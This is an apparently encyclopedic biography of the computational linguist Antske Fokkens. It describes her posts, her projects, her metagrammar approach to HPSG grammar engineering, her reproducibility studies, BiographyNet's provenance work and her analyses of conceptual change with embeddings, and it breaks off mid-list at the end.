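# Antske Fokkens: career and work, from grammar engineering to responsible language technology

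## Career, posts and projects

Antske Fokkens is a Dutch computational linguist and a full professor at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, where she holds a University Research Chair in computational linguistic methods. Computational linguists study language with computational models. In natural language processing (NLP), the applied side of the field, researchers build programs that analyse or produce text. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words. Developers can then adapt it to other tasks.

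Fokkens and Piek Vossen lead VU's Computational Linguistics and Text Mining Lab (CLTL), which began with research on vocabulary and terminology and now works more broadly on language and AI. In her research statement (VU Amsterdam, *prof. dr. Antske Fokkens*), Fokkens asks which patterns natural language has, how to model them, and which computational methods suit which phenomena. One of her current topics is the sometimes subtle ways in which people express a perspective when they write about groups, people or events. This led to her other current topic, what information language models hold in their internal representations and how the models use it.

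### Saarland and the doctorate

Fokkens started in a more traditional part of the field, hand-written grammars. Her earliest papers date from her years at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. The first one the university lists is from 2006, when she and Valia Kordoni presented work on passive sentences at the conference on Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar (HPSG) in Varna, Bulgaria. HPSG is a theory that describes words and phrases as bundles of features that must match when they combine. Linguists can write an HPSG grammar precisely enough for a computer to run it, and she later wrote her thesis on this kind of grammar.

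In 2009 she published a study of Turkish word endings with Laurie Poulson and Emily M. Bender. In 2011 she set out the central idea of her thesis in a single-author paper at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference. That year she also published a paper with Yi Zhang and Bender that offered two techniques for finding redundant material in HPSG grammars. In 2012 she, Tania Avgustinova and Zhang described three projects that used her method.

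Hans Uszkoreit and Bender supervised Fokkens's thesis, *Enhancing Empirical Research for Linguistically Motivated Precision Grammars* (2014), which proposes that grammar writers store rival analyses side by side until the evidence favours one of them. According to a note in Dutch in VU's catalogue entry, she took the degree at Saarland University under German rules, and VU files the thesis as internal research with an external graduation. The same entry misleadingly lists VU as the awarding institution, probably because she was already working in Amsterdam when she finished.

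### Posts at VU Amsterdam

She had moved to VU Amsterdam in 2012, two years before the thesis appeared. Her main project there was BiographyNet, in which she worked with a historian and a computer scientist to look for ways to use NLP on the Biography Portal of the Netherlands, a collection of Dutch biographies. The university also lists two smaller projects at its Network Institute, one on historical research and one on political discourse in the news. She coordinated a third, Can We Handle the News, on what it would take to process all the news published each day.

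In 2015 she won a Veni, a personal grant from the Dutch research council NWO for researchers who have recently taken their doctorates. The year comes from *Members*, a page of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation on the researchers in a joint project. Sommerauer and Fokkens's *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* (2018) lists the grant, number 275-89-029, in its acknowledgements, so there is no real doubt that she held it.

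The research chair dates from 2021, according to the short biography in The Portobello Bookshop's *Antske Fokkens*, which also lists a second post as associate professor in the Applied Geometric Algorithms group at Eindhoven University of Technology. The computer scientist Bettina Speckmann has led that group since 2015, according to TU Eindhoven's *Bettina Speckmann*. The biography is undated, but it must be from 2021 or later because it mentions the chair. Fokkens and Speckmann also published two papers together in 2022, so Fokkens held the Eindhoven post around those years. VU's register of outside activities, which is updated daily, currently lists none for Fokkens. The appointment has probably ended, unless VU does not count a post at another university as an outside activity.

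In 2022 Fokkens and Vivek Srikumar edited the proceedings of the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL), a task that falls to the conference's chairs. On 20 October 2023 she gave her inaugural lecture, the public address that marks a Dutch professor's formal appointment to a chair. VU Amsterdam's *Inaugural lecture by prof.dr. A.S. Fokkens* lists the title as "Computational Linguistics Methods Anno 2023. Wat we moeten leren nu (bijna) iedereen taalmodellen gebruikt" ("What we need to learn now that (almost) everyone uses language models"). On 15 August 2024 she gave an invited keynote, *What Changes in Language Modeling Means for Modeling Language Change* (Fokkens, 2024), at a workshop in Bangkok on computational approaches to historical language change.

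The text of her VU Amsterdam profile describes her as Vice Dean of Research in the Faculty of Humanities, but the heading places her in a Faculty of Social Sciences and Humanities, where VU now also places its communication scientists. She has certainly been vice dean of the older faculty, but it is uncertain whether she holds the same office in the new one.

### Funded projects

Most of this work has been part of large projects with outside funding, nearly all of it public. The table lists the main projects, roughly by start date.

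| Project | Funder | Years | Partners | Fokkens's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiographyNet | Netherlands eScience Center | From 2012 | Huygens ING (historical research institute) | NLP researcher |
| NewsReader | European Union | 2013–2015 | University of the Basque Country, Fondazione Bruno Kessler, LexisNexis and others | Work on the system's architecture |
| Dutch FrameNet | NWO | 2019–2023 | Vossen and others | Probably co-applicant |
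| Hybrid Intelligence | NWO | 2019–2029 | Six Dutch universities | Co-coordinator, with Vossen, of the research line on explainability |
| InTaVia | European Union | November 2020–October 2023 | University for Continuing Education Krems (lead) and seven others | Principal investigator at VU |
| Rethinking News Algorithms | NWO | Papers from 2021 to 2024 | University of Amsterdam, Leiden, Delft; Dutch broadcasters | Member of the team |
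| InDeep | NWO and partner organisations | 2021–2027 | University of Amsterdam (lead), Groningen, Radboud, Tilburg | A principal investigator |
| Digital Infrastructure for Social Science and the Humanities | – | January 2024–October 2029 | – | Project researcher |

The Dutch FrameNet project studied framing, the way a choice of words presents a situation from one side. A FrameNet is a database of typical situations, or frames, with the words and sentences that express them. Dutch did not yet have one, though several other languages did. CLTL set out to collect many texts about the same events so that researchers could compare how different sources framed them. NWO funded the project through its open competition for the humanities. ILLC lists Fokkens as a co-applicant on a grant from NWO's open competition, very likely this one.

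Hybrid Intelligence is the longest of the projects. Its six universities develop systems that work with people instead of replacing them, with demonstrations planned in healthcare, education and science. Fokkens and Vossen coordinate the research line on explanation, in which people and systems should be able to tell each other what is happening, what their goals are and how they plan to reach them. According to CLTL, a particular difficulty is that a system's internal representations may look nothing like human concepts.

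Rethinking News Algorithms brought computational linguists together with specialists in communication science, ethics and recommender systems, the programs that choose which articles a reader sees. The team planned to work out what diversity in the news ought to mean, build a language model to measure it, model how readers choose among articles, and finally test a prototype recommender in a field experiment with media partners. The partners included the Dutch broadcasters NPO, VPRO and RTL.

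InDeep (Interpreting Deep Learning Models for Text and Sound) is a project on interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its output. InterpretingDL's *InDeep* puts the NWO grant at 2 million euros, with in-kind contributions from partners such as the telecoms company KPN and the consultancy Deloitte. The researchers test interpretability techniques on three kinds of task: giving users useful explanations of a system's decisions, adding expert knowledge to improve a model, and letting users influence how a system works. The consortium planned to finish in mid-2026, but VU Amsterdam lists the project as active until 31 August 2027.

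InTaVia joined national databases of biographies to databases of cultural objects, so that people could explore the two together. CORDIS's *In/Tangible European Heritage*, the European Union's record of the project, lists its total cost as just under 3 million euros, of which about 514,000 went to VU. Fokkens's VU profile includes an untitled project that is almost certainly InTaVia. It has exactly the same dates, with Fokkens as principal investigator and Angel Daza as a researcher. In 2022 she and Daza also published a method for expanding abbreviations in a Slovenian biographical dictionary, and the research centre of the Slovenian academy of sciences was one of InTaVia's partners.

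The project that runs until 2029 appears from its title to concern shared research facilities. VU Amsterdam lists Fokkens as a project researcher on it.

### Collaborators and doctoral students

Vossen is the collaborator whose work overlaps most with hers. He is a professor at VU and won the Spinoza Prize, the highest Dutch award in science, in 2013. He also co-founded the Global WordNet Association, which links dictionary databases across languages. The two share the lab and several of the projects above, and they also research perspective together, meaning what a source includes about a subject and the attitude it expresses. They edited a book on this, *Creating a More Transparent Internet*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2022.

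Pia Sommerauer, now an assistant professor at VU, did her doctoral research on her own NWO grant. Fokkens's page in the ACL's online archive lists eleven publications that the two co-wrote between 2018 and 2025. They first studied embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or texts, to find out which properties of things these numbers capture. They later studied how to remove one kind of information from an embedding without damaging the rest. In 2022 they published two papers with Speckmann, Pantea Haghighatkhah and Kevin Verbeek. One applied geometry to this removal problem, and the other used the mathematics of shapes to draw the storyline of a news article as a tree.

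Fokkens has worked on the media with Wouter van Atteveldt, professor of communication science at VU. They studied stereotypes of Muslims in a 2018 paper, took part in the news recommender project, and in 2025 tested with Reshmi Gopalakrishna Pillai how well language models rewrite Dutch news tweets in a given style. Suzan Verberne of Leiden University also worked on the recommender project. She and Fokkens have studied stance detection, in which a program decides whether a text is for or against something. A recommender meant to show readers different viewpoints first has to recognise when two articles express the same one. Their co-author throughout was Myrthe Reuver, the project's doctoral student in computational linguistics.

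Fokkens and Lisa Beinborn supervise Jonathan Kamp's doctorate within InDeep. He studies methods that highlight the words on which a model supposedly based its decision. In *Interpretability in Natural Language Processing*, Kamp describes his topic as the biases in language models and in the methods meant to explain them. The three published a paper together every year from 2022 to 2025. Urja Khurana has worked with Fokkens and Eric Nalisnick over much the same period, first on how stable a model's errors are when only the random starting point of its training changes, and then on definitions of hate speech.

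### Teaching

Fokkens and Hennie van der Vliet coordinate VU's two-year research master's in human language technology and its one-year master's in text mining, language and AI.

In the teaching statement on her VU Amsterdam profile, Fokkens argues mostly for the value of assignments. She wants students to run into the pitfalls of evaluation themselves, not just hear in a lecture that careful evaluation matters, so they have to base a hypothesis on linguistic theory and test it with sound methods. She thinks this shows the teacher whether students have understood the theory and helps students see why they need it. She holds that this applies as much to students who will work in companies as to future researchers. The lab also brings its own research on method into the courses, which she thinks makes them more attractive because students can see which questions in the field are still open.

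## Doctoral work: comparing rival grammars of the same language

Fokkens's doctoral research dealt with a problem every writer of computer grammars faces. There is usually more than one workable way to describe a construction, and the writer has to pick one long before knowing which is best.

### Implemented grammars and HPSG

An implemented grammar is a set of files containing the words and rules of a language in a form that a computer can run. A program called a parser uses these files to analyse a sentence and returns every structure and meaning the rules allow, or nothing if the sentence breaks the rules. With the grammars Fokkens worked on, a program called a generator can also start from a meaning and produce the sentences that express it.

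In HPSG, each word's bundle of features includes its part of speech, its person and number, and a list of what it must combine with. In "Kim loves Sandy", an example from Müller's *Deep Linguistic Analysis, Interfaces and World Knowledge* (2013), "loves" needs an object and a third-person singular subject. It first combines with "Sandy" to form "loves Sandy", which still needs a subject. "Kim" is third-person singular and completes the sentence, but the grammar rejects "I loves Sandy" because "I" is first person.

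### How early choices limit later ones

Grammar writers roughly agree that a good analysis fits the data, is clear and runs fast. But Fokkens (2011) explained in *Metagrammar Engineering* that analyses of different constructions interact, so nobody can judge one alone. Most writers pick an analysis, keep building the grammar, and go back if the analysis fails. A more careful writer can maintain two versions of the grammar by hand, but that soon becomes too much work.

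Even a careful test covers only the grammar as it stands at the time, so a writer may reject an analysis that would have worked if an earlier choice had been different. The finished grammar then depends partly on the order in which the writer treated the constructions. This may make an application slower than necessary, but Fokkens thought it a more serious problem for linguists who write grammars to find out how a language works. If there is a truth in a grammar, she wrote, it should "not depend on the order in which phenomena are treated".

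She and Bender collected examples from colleagues for *Time Travel in Grammar Engineering*, a paper in the proceedings edited by Duchier and Parmentier (2013). Francis Bond found it hard to tell which parts of a Japanese grammar belonged to obsolete analyses. Montserrat Marimon knew that her Spanish grammar needed a new treatment of word order, but had put the work on hold because so much else depended on the old one. Tracy King's team had changed its mind several times about whether English adjectives have subjects, and each change took so long that she declared the last one final.

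### The metagrammar

Fokkens's remedy was to postpone the choice. The grammar writer stops editing a single grammar and instead works on a metagrammar, a store of alternative analyses from which a program generates complete grammars. The work goes in a cycle:

1. The writer picks a construction and adds test sentences for it, both well-formed and ill-formed.
2. The writer adds one or more analyses of it to the metagrammar, with whatever adjustments they need to work alongside the analyses already there.
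3. A short settings file, called a choices file, specifies which analyses go into a particular grammar. The writer keeps one such file for each combination worth following.
4. The program generates all these grammars, and a parser runs each of them on all the test sentences.
5. The writer compares how many good sentences each grammar accepts, how many bad ones it lets through and how fast it runs. An analysis goes only when the evidence against it is strong enough. Otherwise it stays for the next round.

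This needs a machine because there are too many combinations to test by hand. Ten independent choices with two options each give 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible grammars. A writer who settles each choice as it comes up finishes with one of them. Even a writer who tries both options each time runs only two complete grammars, which differ in the tenth choice. Real choices are rarely independent, and some combinations do not work at all, but the writer can find that out only by trying them.

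Fokkens and Bender compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the alternatives to what we observe are also real. A grammar writer can develop several versions of a grammar in parallel for a while. If decisive evidence turns up years later, the version with the right early choice already exists and includes everything added since.

### The Grammar Matrix and DELPH-IN

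Fokkens built her generating software by adapting the LinGO Grammar Matrix, a toolkit from the University of Washington and Stanford that creates starter grammars. Its developers extracted what existing grammars of English, German and Japanese had in common and made this the core of every new grammar. A linguist fills in a web questionnaire about features of a language, such as its word order and how it marks case. The software saves the answers in a choices file, looks up a matching analysis for each and combines these analyses with the core. Fokkens was one of the toolkit's developers, and in 2010 she co-wrote a paper on this customisation system with Bender and others.

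The Matrix offers one analysis for each type of language, and the linguist extends the grammar by hand after downloading it. Fokkens's version could hold several analyses of the same construction, and the linguist kept developing the grammar inside the system that generated it.

Both projects belong to DELPH-IN, an international group of grammar writers who share a file format, open-source tools and one version of HPSG. *Spanish Resource Grammar version 2023* (2023) describes the group's English Resource Grammar as the largest engineered grammar known to the paper's authors. The shared tools mattered for Fokkens's method because they include software that runs a grammar on a set of test sentences and records exactly how it differs from another version.

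### Auxiliary verbs in German and Dutch

Her 2011 paper tested the idea on auxiliaries, verbs such as "have" and "can" that accompany a main verb. In the Dutch sentence "Ik zou het boek willen lezen" ("I would like to read the book"), the auxiliary "willen" stands between "lezen" ("read") and its object "het boek" ("the book"). A parser that joins neighbouring words therefore has to combine "willen" with "lezen" before attaching the object.

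The standard HPSG solution is argument composition, which Erhard Hinrichs and Tsuneko Nakazawa proposed for German. The auxiliary's dictionary entry copies the arguments its main verb requires, so "willen" takes on the subject and object required by "lezen". This gives the right sentences, but the number and type of the auxiliary's arguments are unspecified until it combines with its verb. The parser tries to combine the auxiliary with whatever stands next to it, then with the next thing, and in the worst case the number of attempts grows exponentially with sentence length. A generator has even more combinations to try, because it has no given word order to rule any out.

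The rival analysis comes from Bender's grammar of Wambaya, an Australian language, and Bender credits the key idea to Dan Flickinger. In this analysis, the auxiliary requires only a verb. A special rule joins the two and passes the verb's remaining requirements on to the new phrase. The parser doesn't have to guess because the verb is already known at that point.

This auxiliary+verb analysis does not cover every word order. Dutch and German speakers occasionally put the main verb first and leave other verbs at the end, as in "Gezien zou de man haar kunnen hebben" ("The man should have been able to see her"), where "gezien" ("seen") is too far from "hebben" ("have") for the rule to apply. Fokkens added two rather complicated rules for such sentences and tested both analyses with and without them, which made four grammars each for German, Dutch and Flemish, twelve in all.

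The test sentences were main clauses with up to three auxiliaries, averaging between six and seven words. Fokkens used nine or ten made-up words instead of real ones so that ambiguous words would not affect the comparison. She took the permitted word orders from published descriptions and used a program to generate all the impossible ones. The full German set had 6,926 strings, of which 116 were grammatical, and the Dutch set had 14,654, of which 177 were grammatical.

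All twelve grammars accepted exactly the sentences they were meant to accept, so they differed only in efficiency. On grammatical sentences, the auxiliary+verb analysis cut the parser's processing steps by 73.2% on average, the partial analyses it built by 56.3% and its memory use by 32.9%. In the German grammars with full coverage, steps per sentence fell from 684 to 148.

The differences in generation were much larger. The table gives the number of partial analyses (edges) that the generator built for sentences with a verb that takes two objects, such as "give". The software stopped at 40,000 edges.

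| Language | Auxiliaries | Argument composition | Auxiliary+verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0 | 212 | 230 |
| Dutch | 1 | 14,968 | 378 |
| Dutch | 2 | Over 40,000 | 910 |
| German | 0 | 306 | 351 |
| German | 1 | Over 40,000 | 608 |
| German | 2 | Over 40,000 | 1,379 |

Argument composition takes slightly less computation when a sentence has no auxiliary, but it is unworkable for German sentences that have one. The comparison is unusually well controlled because one program generated all the grammars from the same source, so they differed only in the analyses being tested.

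However, the study shows only which analysis a computer can process faster, and that may have nothing to do with which one is true of German. Fokkens did not claim to have settled even the question of efficiency. Other German and Dutch grammars treat word order differently, which might reduce the problem with argument composition. But she expected subordinate clauses and modifiers to widen the gap, because they give the parser more wrong combinations to try.

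### From a small test to a large grammar

The twelve grammars were tiny, which left open whether the method would work in a large one. Fokkens developed it into CLIMB (Comparative Libraries of Implementations with Matrix Basis) and tested it in her thesis with a German metagrammar. In *Enhancing Empirical Research for Linguistically Motivated Precision Grammars* she compared rival analyses of German word order as well as auxiliaries. Word order is a hard test because it affects nearly every other part of the grammar. She concluded that the method makes grammar writing more systematic, and that splitting a grammar into separate analyses also makes it easier to develop grammars of related languages side by side.

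Shortly before Fokkens finished, she and Bender reported the size of the German project. It had five variations covering the alternatives for word order and auxiliaries. Combined with different treatments of vocabulary and word endings, these filled 25 choices files. The code for the analyses had grown from 3,651 lines in the original Matrix to 13,032, and a single generated grammar had about 7,300 lines. The work took two and a half years and was a side project for most of that time.

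In *CLIMB grammars*, Fokkens, Avgustinova and Zhang (2012) compared the development time of the German metagrammar with that of Cheetah, a German grammar by Bart Cramer. Fokkens needed about six months to match Cheetah's coverage of its own 105 development sentences, while Cramer had reported a year of work. Both were graduate students and native speakers of Dutch, with similar experience. Fokkens's six months included a month rebuilding her first design, as well as work on Dutch and Danish. Still, the comparison covers only two people, and Fokkens and her coauthors concede that it cannot be conclusive. The result makes it unlikely that the method slows a grammar writer down very much, but one pair of grammars is not enough to show that it makes the work twice as fast.

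The same paper compared the grammars on 510 well-formed and 616 ill-formed German sentences. The best CLIMB version covered 99.8% of the well-formed sentences and accepted 1.1% of the ill-formed ones, while Cheetah covered 81.4% and accepted 15.7%. The paper notes that these figures are not evidence of quality, because Fokkens had developed her grammar on the same sentences.

The Slavic project instead measured how much work it took to convert an existing grammar. After 36 hours, the team had reproduced 70% of a Russian grammar and 84% of the core it shared with other Slavic languages. This partial version already handled all 280 of the Russian grammar's basic test sentences. The team expected the whole conversion to take about two working weeks, and by 2013 the system could generate the complete Russian grammar. But much of that grammar consisted of large hierarchies of types, and writing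 these in a choices file took as much work as writing them directly.

The Mandarin work was only a plan to merge two grammars from different institutes, so it gives no evidence about time, but it does show another use of the method. One grammar distinguished three kinds of relative clause, while the other had a single, vaguer analysis. Fokkens and colleagues proposed to keep both analyses and let users switch between them.

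Fokkens also worked on removing what old design choices leave behind in a grammar. Fokkens and Zhang's *Grammar Spring Cleaning* explains how the two techniques from her 2011 paper with Zhang and Bender, *Spring Cleaning and Grammar Compression*, differ. Her algorithm removes every type definition that makes no difference to what the grammar can analyse. Zhang's calculates the smallest number of types that would still give the same analyses for every input. Fokkens built the cleaning step into CLIMB, where it helps grammar writers see which parts of a grammar are worth moving into the metagrammar.

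### Is it worth the trouble?

The best argument for the method is that grammar writers often encounter the construction that would decide between two analyses only years into a project, when many other analyses already depend on the one they chose first. Bond, Marimon and King all had good reasons to change their grammars, but the changes would have taken too much work. Maintaining the alternatives takes some work every week, but it spares the writer a later revision that may be too large to carry out.

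The notes Fokkens kept in *gCLIMB for German*, last updated at the end of 2012, show how much weekly work it took to maintain alternative versions of the grammar, since each addition could cause errors in any of them. When she added yes-no questions, the argument-composition version began to accept the ungrammatical "Hat schlafen der Mann können" (roughly "Has sleep the man can"), but the auxiliary+verb version still worked correctly. Later, a new kind of subordinate clause broke the auxiliary+verb version, and a new class of verbs made the argument-composition version reject ordinary sentences like "Er will schlafen und tanzt" ("He wants to sleep and dances").

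Fokkens and colleagues answered that the tests can run in parallel and that the writer can concentrate on the most promising version and repair the others later. A writer who tires of the method can generate the best grammar and continue by hand. They admitted that having to do some programming in Python was a drawback. Fokkens later made a version in which writers stay in the grammar's own notation, and another, SHORT-CLIMB, that adds alternatives to a large existing grammar without rebuilding it. These options make the extra work manageable, but if repairs are put off, the neglected versions are not fully ready when the evidence arrives.

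The evidence also covers only two phenomena in one language family, auxiliaries and word order, though both are central to German. Nobody has kept anything like ten deep choices open at once. Fokkens acknowledged that no one can implement every alternative and that a grammar writer may never think of the best one, so the final grammar still depends partly on the order of work. She claimed only that writers can keep their options open for longer and then choose on better grounds.

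The most damaging objection to CLIMB applies to hand-written grammars in general. *Improving the feasibility of precision-oriented HPSG parsing* (Cramer, 2011) named long development time as a main barrier to such grammars and noted that statistical parsers suffer less from it. The field has since moved to systems that learn from data, and developers who want a program to process text now rarely start by writing a grammar. For them the objection is close to decisive. It has much less force for linguists, who want explicit claims about a language that a computer can check. They cannot tell from a language model's fluent Dutch which analysis of "willen" is right.

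Language models may make the metagrammar more useful. Lam (2026), in *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, had two OpenAI models write grammars for 50 Cantonese sentences in Lexical-Functional Grammar, a relative of HPSG. When GPT-5.4, the stronger model, was given only a sentence, 84% of its rules were formally correct, but only 40% of its grammars gave a good or excellent analysis. The second figure rose to 66% when Lam also supplied the target structure. When each grammar had to cover three sentences and no target structures were given, only one in ten was good. The models wrote plausible rules, but the rules often didn't work together. The models worked from a single prompt with one sample grammar, and a model that could run the parser and correct its mistakes would probably do better. If candidate analyses become easy to produce, grammar writers will have more of them to compare.

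### Use today

The Grammar Matrix is still in use. In 2022 Fokkens and seven colleagues published a long review of its first twenty years. Students on a University of Washington course have used it to build grammars of many languages, and it is the basis for grammars of Norwegian, Modern Greek and Italian. Researchers are also finding new uses for DELPH-IN's tools. *Grammar Assistance Using Syntactic Structures (GAUSS)* (2024) describes a project that relies on the group's ACE parser.

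CLIMB has had less influence. Few grammar writers outside Fokkens's circle seem to have adopted the practice of keeping rival analyses side by side. CLIMB's most lasting effect may be on the LinGO Grammar Matrix. Work on the Germanic grammars led to new treatments of adjectives, questions and relative clauses, among other things, which Bender called the biggest revision of existing analyses since the toolkit began. But most later work on the Matrix has added new constructions and ways to derive grammars automatically from annotated texts.

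## Making text analysis reliable for historians and media researchers

Fokkens knew exactly how the German grammars she compared differed. The historians and social scientists she began working with at VU Amsterdam, however, rely on tools that other people have built, and often know little more about them than their average accuracy. She has argued since 2013 that average accuracy is not enough. A tool can be right nine times out of ten and still mislead a historian if most of its mistakes concern one of the groups or periods being compared. Researchers therefore need to see how a tool arrived at each result and check for the errors that matter to their own question.

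### Two experiments that were hard to repeat

In *Offspring from Reproduction Problems* (2013), Fokkens, van Erp and colleagues tried to repeat two published experiments. In one, Ted Pedersen had compared several measures of how closely two words are related. All of them used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. He ranked 30 pairs of words with each measure and compared each ranking with a human one. The score, Spearman's ρ, is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

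The team used the same versions of WordNet and the software as Pedersen but got different results. They could explain the difference only because Pedersen, who became a co-author, was able to supply his scores for the individual word pairs. He had included every part of speech, while the first attempt to repeat his work included only nouns. There were also two sets of human scores for the same 30 pairs, and his program ranked tied pairs in an unusual way. Authors rarely mention such details, so the team varied them systematically to see how much they affected the results.

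| Detail varied | Largest change in ρ | Cases in which a measure's rank changed |
|---|---|---|
| Version of WordNet and its software | 0.44 | 223 of 252 |
| Set of human scores | 0.24 | 359 of 504 |
| Parts of speech included | 0.09 | 208 of 504 |
| Settings of the individual measure | 0.08 | 37 of 90 |

These are the extremes, and most changes in ρ were below 0.10, but even small changes often reordered the measures. The measure called "vector" scored from 0.48 to 0.92 and ranked from first to eleventh. Pedersen asked which measure comes closest to human judgement, and the answer depended on choices that most papers don't report.

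The other experiment tested a program by Nuno Freire and colleagues that finds the names of people, places and organisations in cultural heritage records. Freire could not share the code, so Marieke van Erp rebuilt the program from the published description, with his advice. The usual measure for such programs is the F-score, which combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers it finds). The original program scored 69, but the rebuilt one scored 49.45.

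The team never fully explained the gap, but they found that the score depended heavily on how they prepared and divided the data. Removing punctuation and similar characters lowered it by 15 points, and dividing the data into training and test portions by sentence instead of by record raised it by 8.57. They asked whether an improvement of a few per cent can show that a new method is better when dividing the data differently can change the score by more.

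In the WordNet case, the team learned how unstable the ranking was only by trying to reproduce it exactly. This is a good answer to Chris Drummond's argument that exact replication is uninteresting because it yields no new insights. The time required is a harder objection. One preparatory step in the name experiment took 30 hours per run, and the team admitted that nobody can do such tests for every evaluation. They suggested that researchers share their code and data and that conferences reward replication, so that others, including students, could take up some of the work, though the tests would still take time.

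### BiographyNet and the record of where facts come from

In the BiographyNet project, Fokkens faced the same problem with users who could not be expected to rerun a program. The Biography Portal of the Netherlands contains about 125,000 biographies of some 76,000 people, from 23 sources that go back to the eighteenth century. It has searchable fields for basic facts such as date of birth, but most of the information is in running text. Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues (2018) report in *BiographyNet*, an overview of the project, that collecting and analysing the facts about just 71 governors-general of the Dutch East Indies by hand took two weeks.

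The team therefore ran the texts through a series of programs that identified names, dates, occupations, family relations and events, with the people and places involved. Another program looked for positive and negative opinions. A final step combined the results. Given "her father was a doctor" in a woman's biography, it linked "doctor" to "father" and "her" to the woman, so that it recorded the father, not his daughter, as the doctor.

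Biographical dictionaries are biased. In the three large general ones, women have 2.1% to 7% of the entries. The team thought historians could cope with this because they always work with incomplete sources. But NLP tools add other biases, which historians are less used to looking for. Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues (2014) had warned in an earlier *BiographyNet* paper that such a bias can affect the hypothesis a scholar is testing.

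Their standard example is a program that resolves an ambiguous place name by choosing the place nearest the Netherlands. It will be right nearly every time, because almost everyone in the portal lived in the Netherlands. A historian can safely use it to find which region officials in The Hague came from. But it is useless for officials in the colonies, because colonists named many towns after Dutch ones and the program would put all of these in Europe.

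A tool's errors can look like a historical difference. Suppose there are 1,000 biographies, 800 of men and 200 of women, and every one mentions an occupation. A program finds the occupation in 760 of the men's biographies and 140 of the women's, so its overall accuracy is 90%. But it finds 95% of the men's occupations and only 70% of the women's, perhaps because the biographers gave men job titles and wrote that women "kept the shop going". A historian who trusts the output will report that 5% of the men and 30% of the women had no occupation, a difference that comes entirely from the program.

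To address this, the team recorded the provenance of each piece of information, meaning where it came from and which tools processed it. They used PROV, a web standard for describing the source of data, the processes applied to it and the people responsible. They stored the programs' results in a new description of each person beside the original one, so nothing was overwritten, and linked each extracted fact to the exact words in the biography that it came from. They also recorded the exact version of every program so that developers could rebuild the same dataset later.

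A record this detailed may be unreadable to the historians it is meant for. Ockeloen, Fokkens and colleagues conceded in a third *BiographyNet* paper, on provenance, that few historians would understand the finer technical details. They proposed giving developers the full record and historians a simpler view. This view would show whether a fact came from the portal's own fields or from a program, with a link to the text and a plain description of any strategy that might bias the result, such as the preference for Dutch places. In the planned interface, a historian could click on a birth date to see which biographies agreed with it and which contradicted it.

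Interviews with historians suggest that this was the right priority. They cared a great deal about getting back to the original source, but only some wanted to know how the tools worked. A serious limitation is that a link to the source lets a historian catch a wrong fact but not a missing one. In the invented example, the historian would have no link to follow for the 60 women whose occupations the program missed.

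For a study of who is mentioned most often in the portal, the team replaced the name-finding program with a crude search for anything that looked like a name. The search returned many false matches, which a historian could discard at a glance, but it was less likely to leave out an important person.

They also proposed "hypothesis-based sampling". Suppose a historian thinks one dictionary is more subjective than another. The historian reads a sample from both, including texts the program rated as very, moderately and not at all subjective. The program's exact accuracy matters less than whether its errors fall equally on both dictionaries. In the invented example, reading 100 biographies of each sex would turn up about five missed occupations among the men and 30 among the women. This answers the objection about cost well, because the historian checks only what the question depends on.

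It is less clear how well all this worked in practice, because the evaluation was still unfinished in March 2016, near the end of the project. The BiographyNet team concluded that such projects should start by setting up their evaluation. They made a convincing case for recording provenance, but had not yet shown that historians reach better conclusions with it.

Fokkens later returned to the same collection with Angel Daza. In *Choosing the Right Tool for You*, they tested four name-finding tools on 346 hand-labelled biographies. The table gives the F-scores on raw text, averaged over people, places and organisations.

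| What counts as a correct answer | Stanza | Flair | XLM-R | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact name in the exact position | 67.8 | 67.5 | 68.5 | 0.6 |
| A name that partly overlaps the right one | 70.1 | 72.9 | 71.3 | 2.2 |
| Each name once per biography, in any position | 61.2 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 53.8 |

Flair's reported score on a standard Dutch test was 94.5, far above anything it achieved here. GPT-3.5 found many of the names but gave nearly random positions for them. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. But the choice of scoring rule still matters, because historians need positions to check each mention in a biography but not to find out which people appear in it.

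Daza and Fokkens also found an easy way to start checking the tools without hand-labelled data. They put the number of names each tool found in each biography into a spreadsheet and coloured the cells, so that documents on which the tools disagreed stood out. One was the biography of the noblewoman Charlotte Sophie von Aldenburg, which lists the places she was lady of. Stanza mistook these places for people. The method needs hardly any technical skill, but it cannot reveal an error that all the tools make.

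### Tracing the concept of racism

Historians also use NLP to study how ideas change, often with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. If the embeddings of two words become more alike from one decade to the next, people have probably begun to use the words more similarly.

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2019), in *Conceptual Change and Distributional Semantic Models*, tested how far researchers can rely on such models to study conceptual change. They chose the concept of racism because social scientists had already described how it shifted in the twentieth century from claims about biology to claims about culture. From that literature they derived 47 predictions about pairs of words, for example that "cultural" would move closer to "values" and "racial" would move away from "inferior".

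They deliberately began with the naive approach, using ready-made embeddings that had done well in earlier research. These came from two collections of English text, the balanced but fairly small Corpus of Historical American English and the much larger but unbalanced Google Ngram corpus. Ten word pairs shifted significantly in the predicted direction in at least one collection, though only three did so in both. A researcher might well have published these results as confirmation.

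Sommerauer and Fokkens then compared three kinds of model on the Google data. The original embeddings came from word2vec, which learns by predicting which words occur near each other. The second kind, PPMI, records which words occur together more often than by chance, and the third, SVD, compresses those records. In all three, "cultures" and "values" moved closer together. But "cultural" and "inferior" moved apart in word2vec and SVD, and closer together in PPMI.

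Word2vec also starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text can give different results. Sommerauer and Fokkens trained it three times on the American corpus, changing only the starting numbers. For the 1900s, only 11 of the 25 words closest to "racial" were the same in all three versions, compared with 18 for the 1990s, which had about 30% more text.

The most instructive check used control words, which should not have changed in the same way. "Immigrants" had seemed to drift away from "races", but the control word "nurse" showed much the same pattern. The shift may therefore come from the word "races", which can also mean sporting contests, rather than from attitudes to immigrants.

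In the end, only two of five apparent findings held up. "Cultures" and "values" did move closer, and "racial" became a word for discussing racism as a problem, with neighbours such as "discrimination" and "segregation". Sommerauer and Fokkens advised researchers to do the following:

- State a range of testable predictions before looking at the results.
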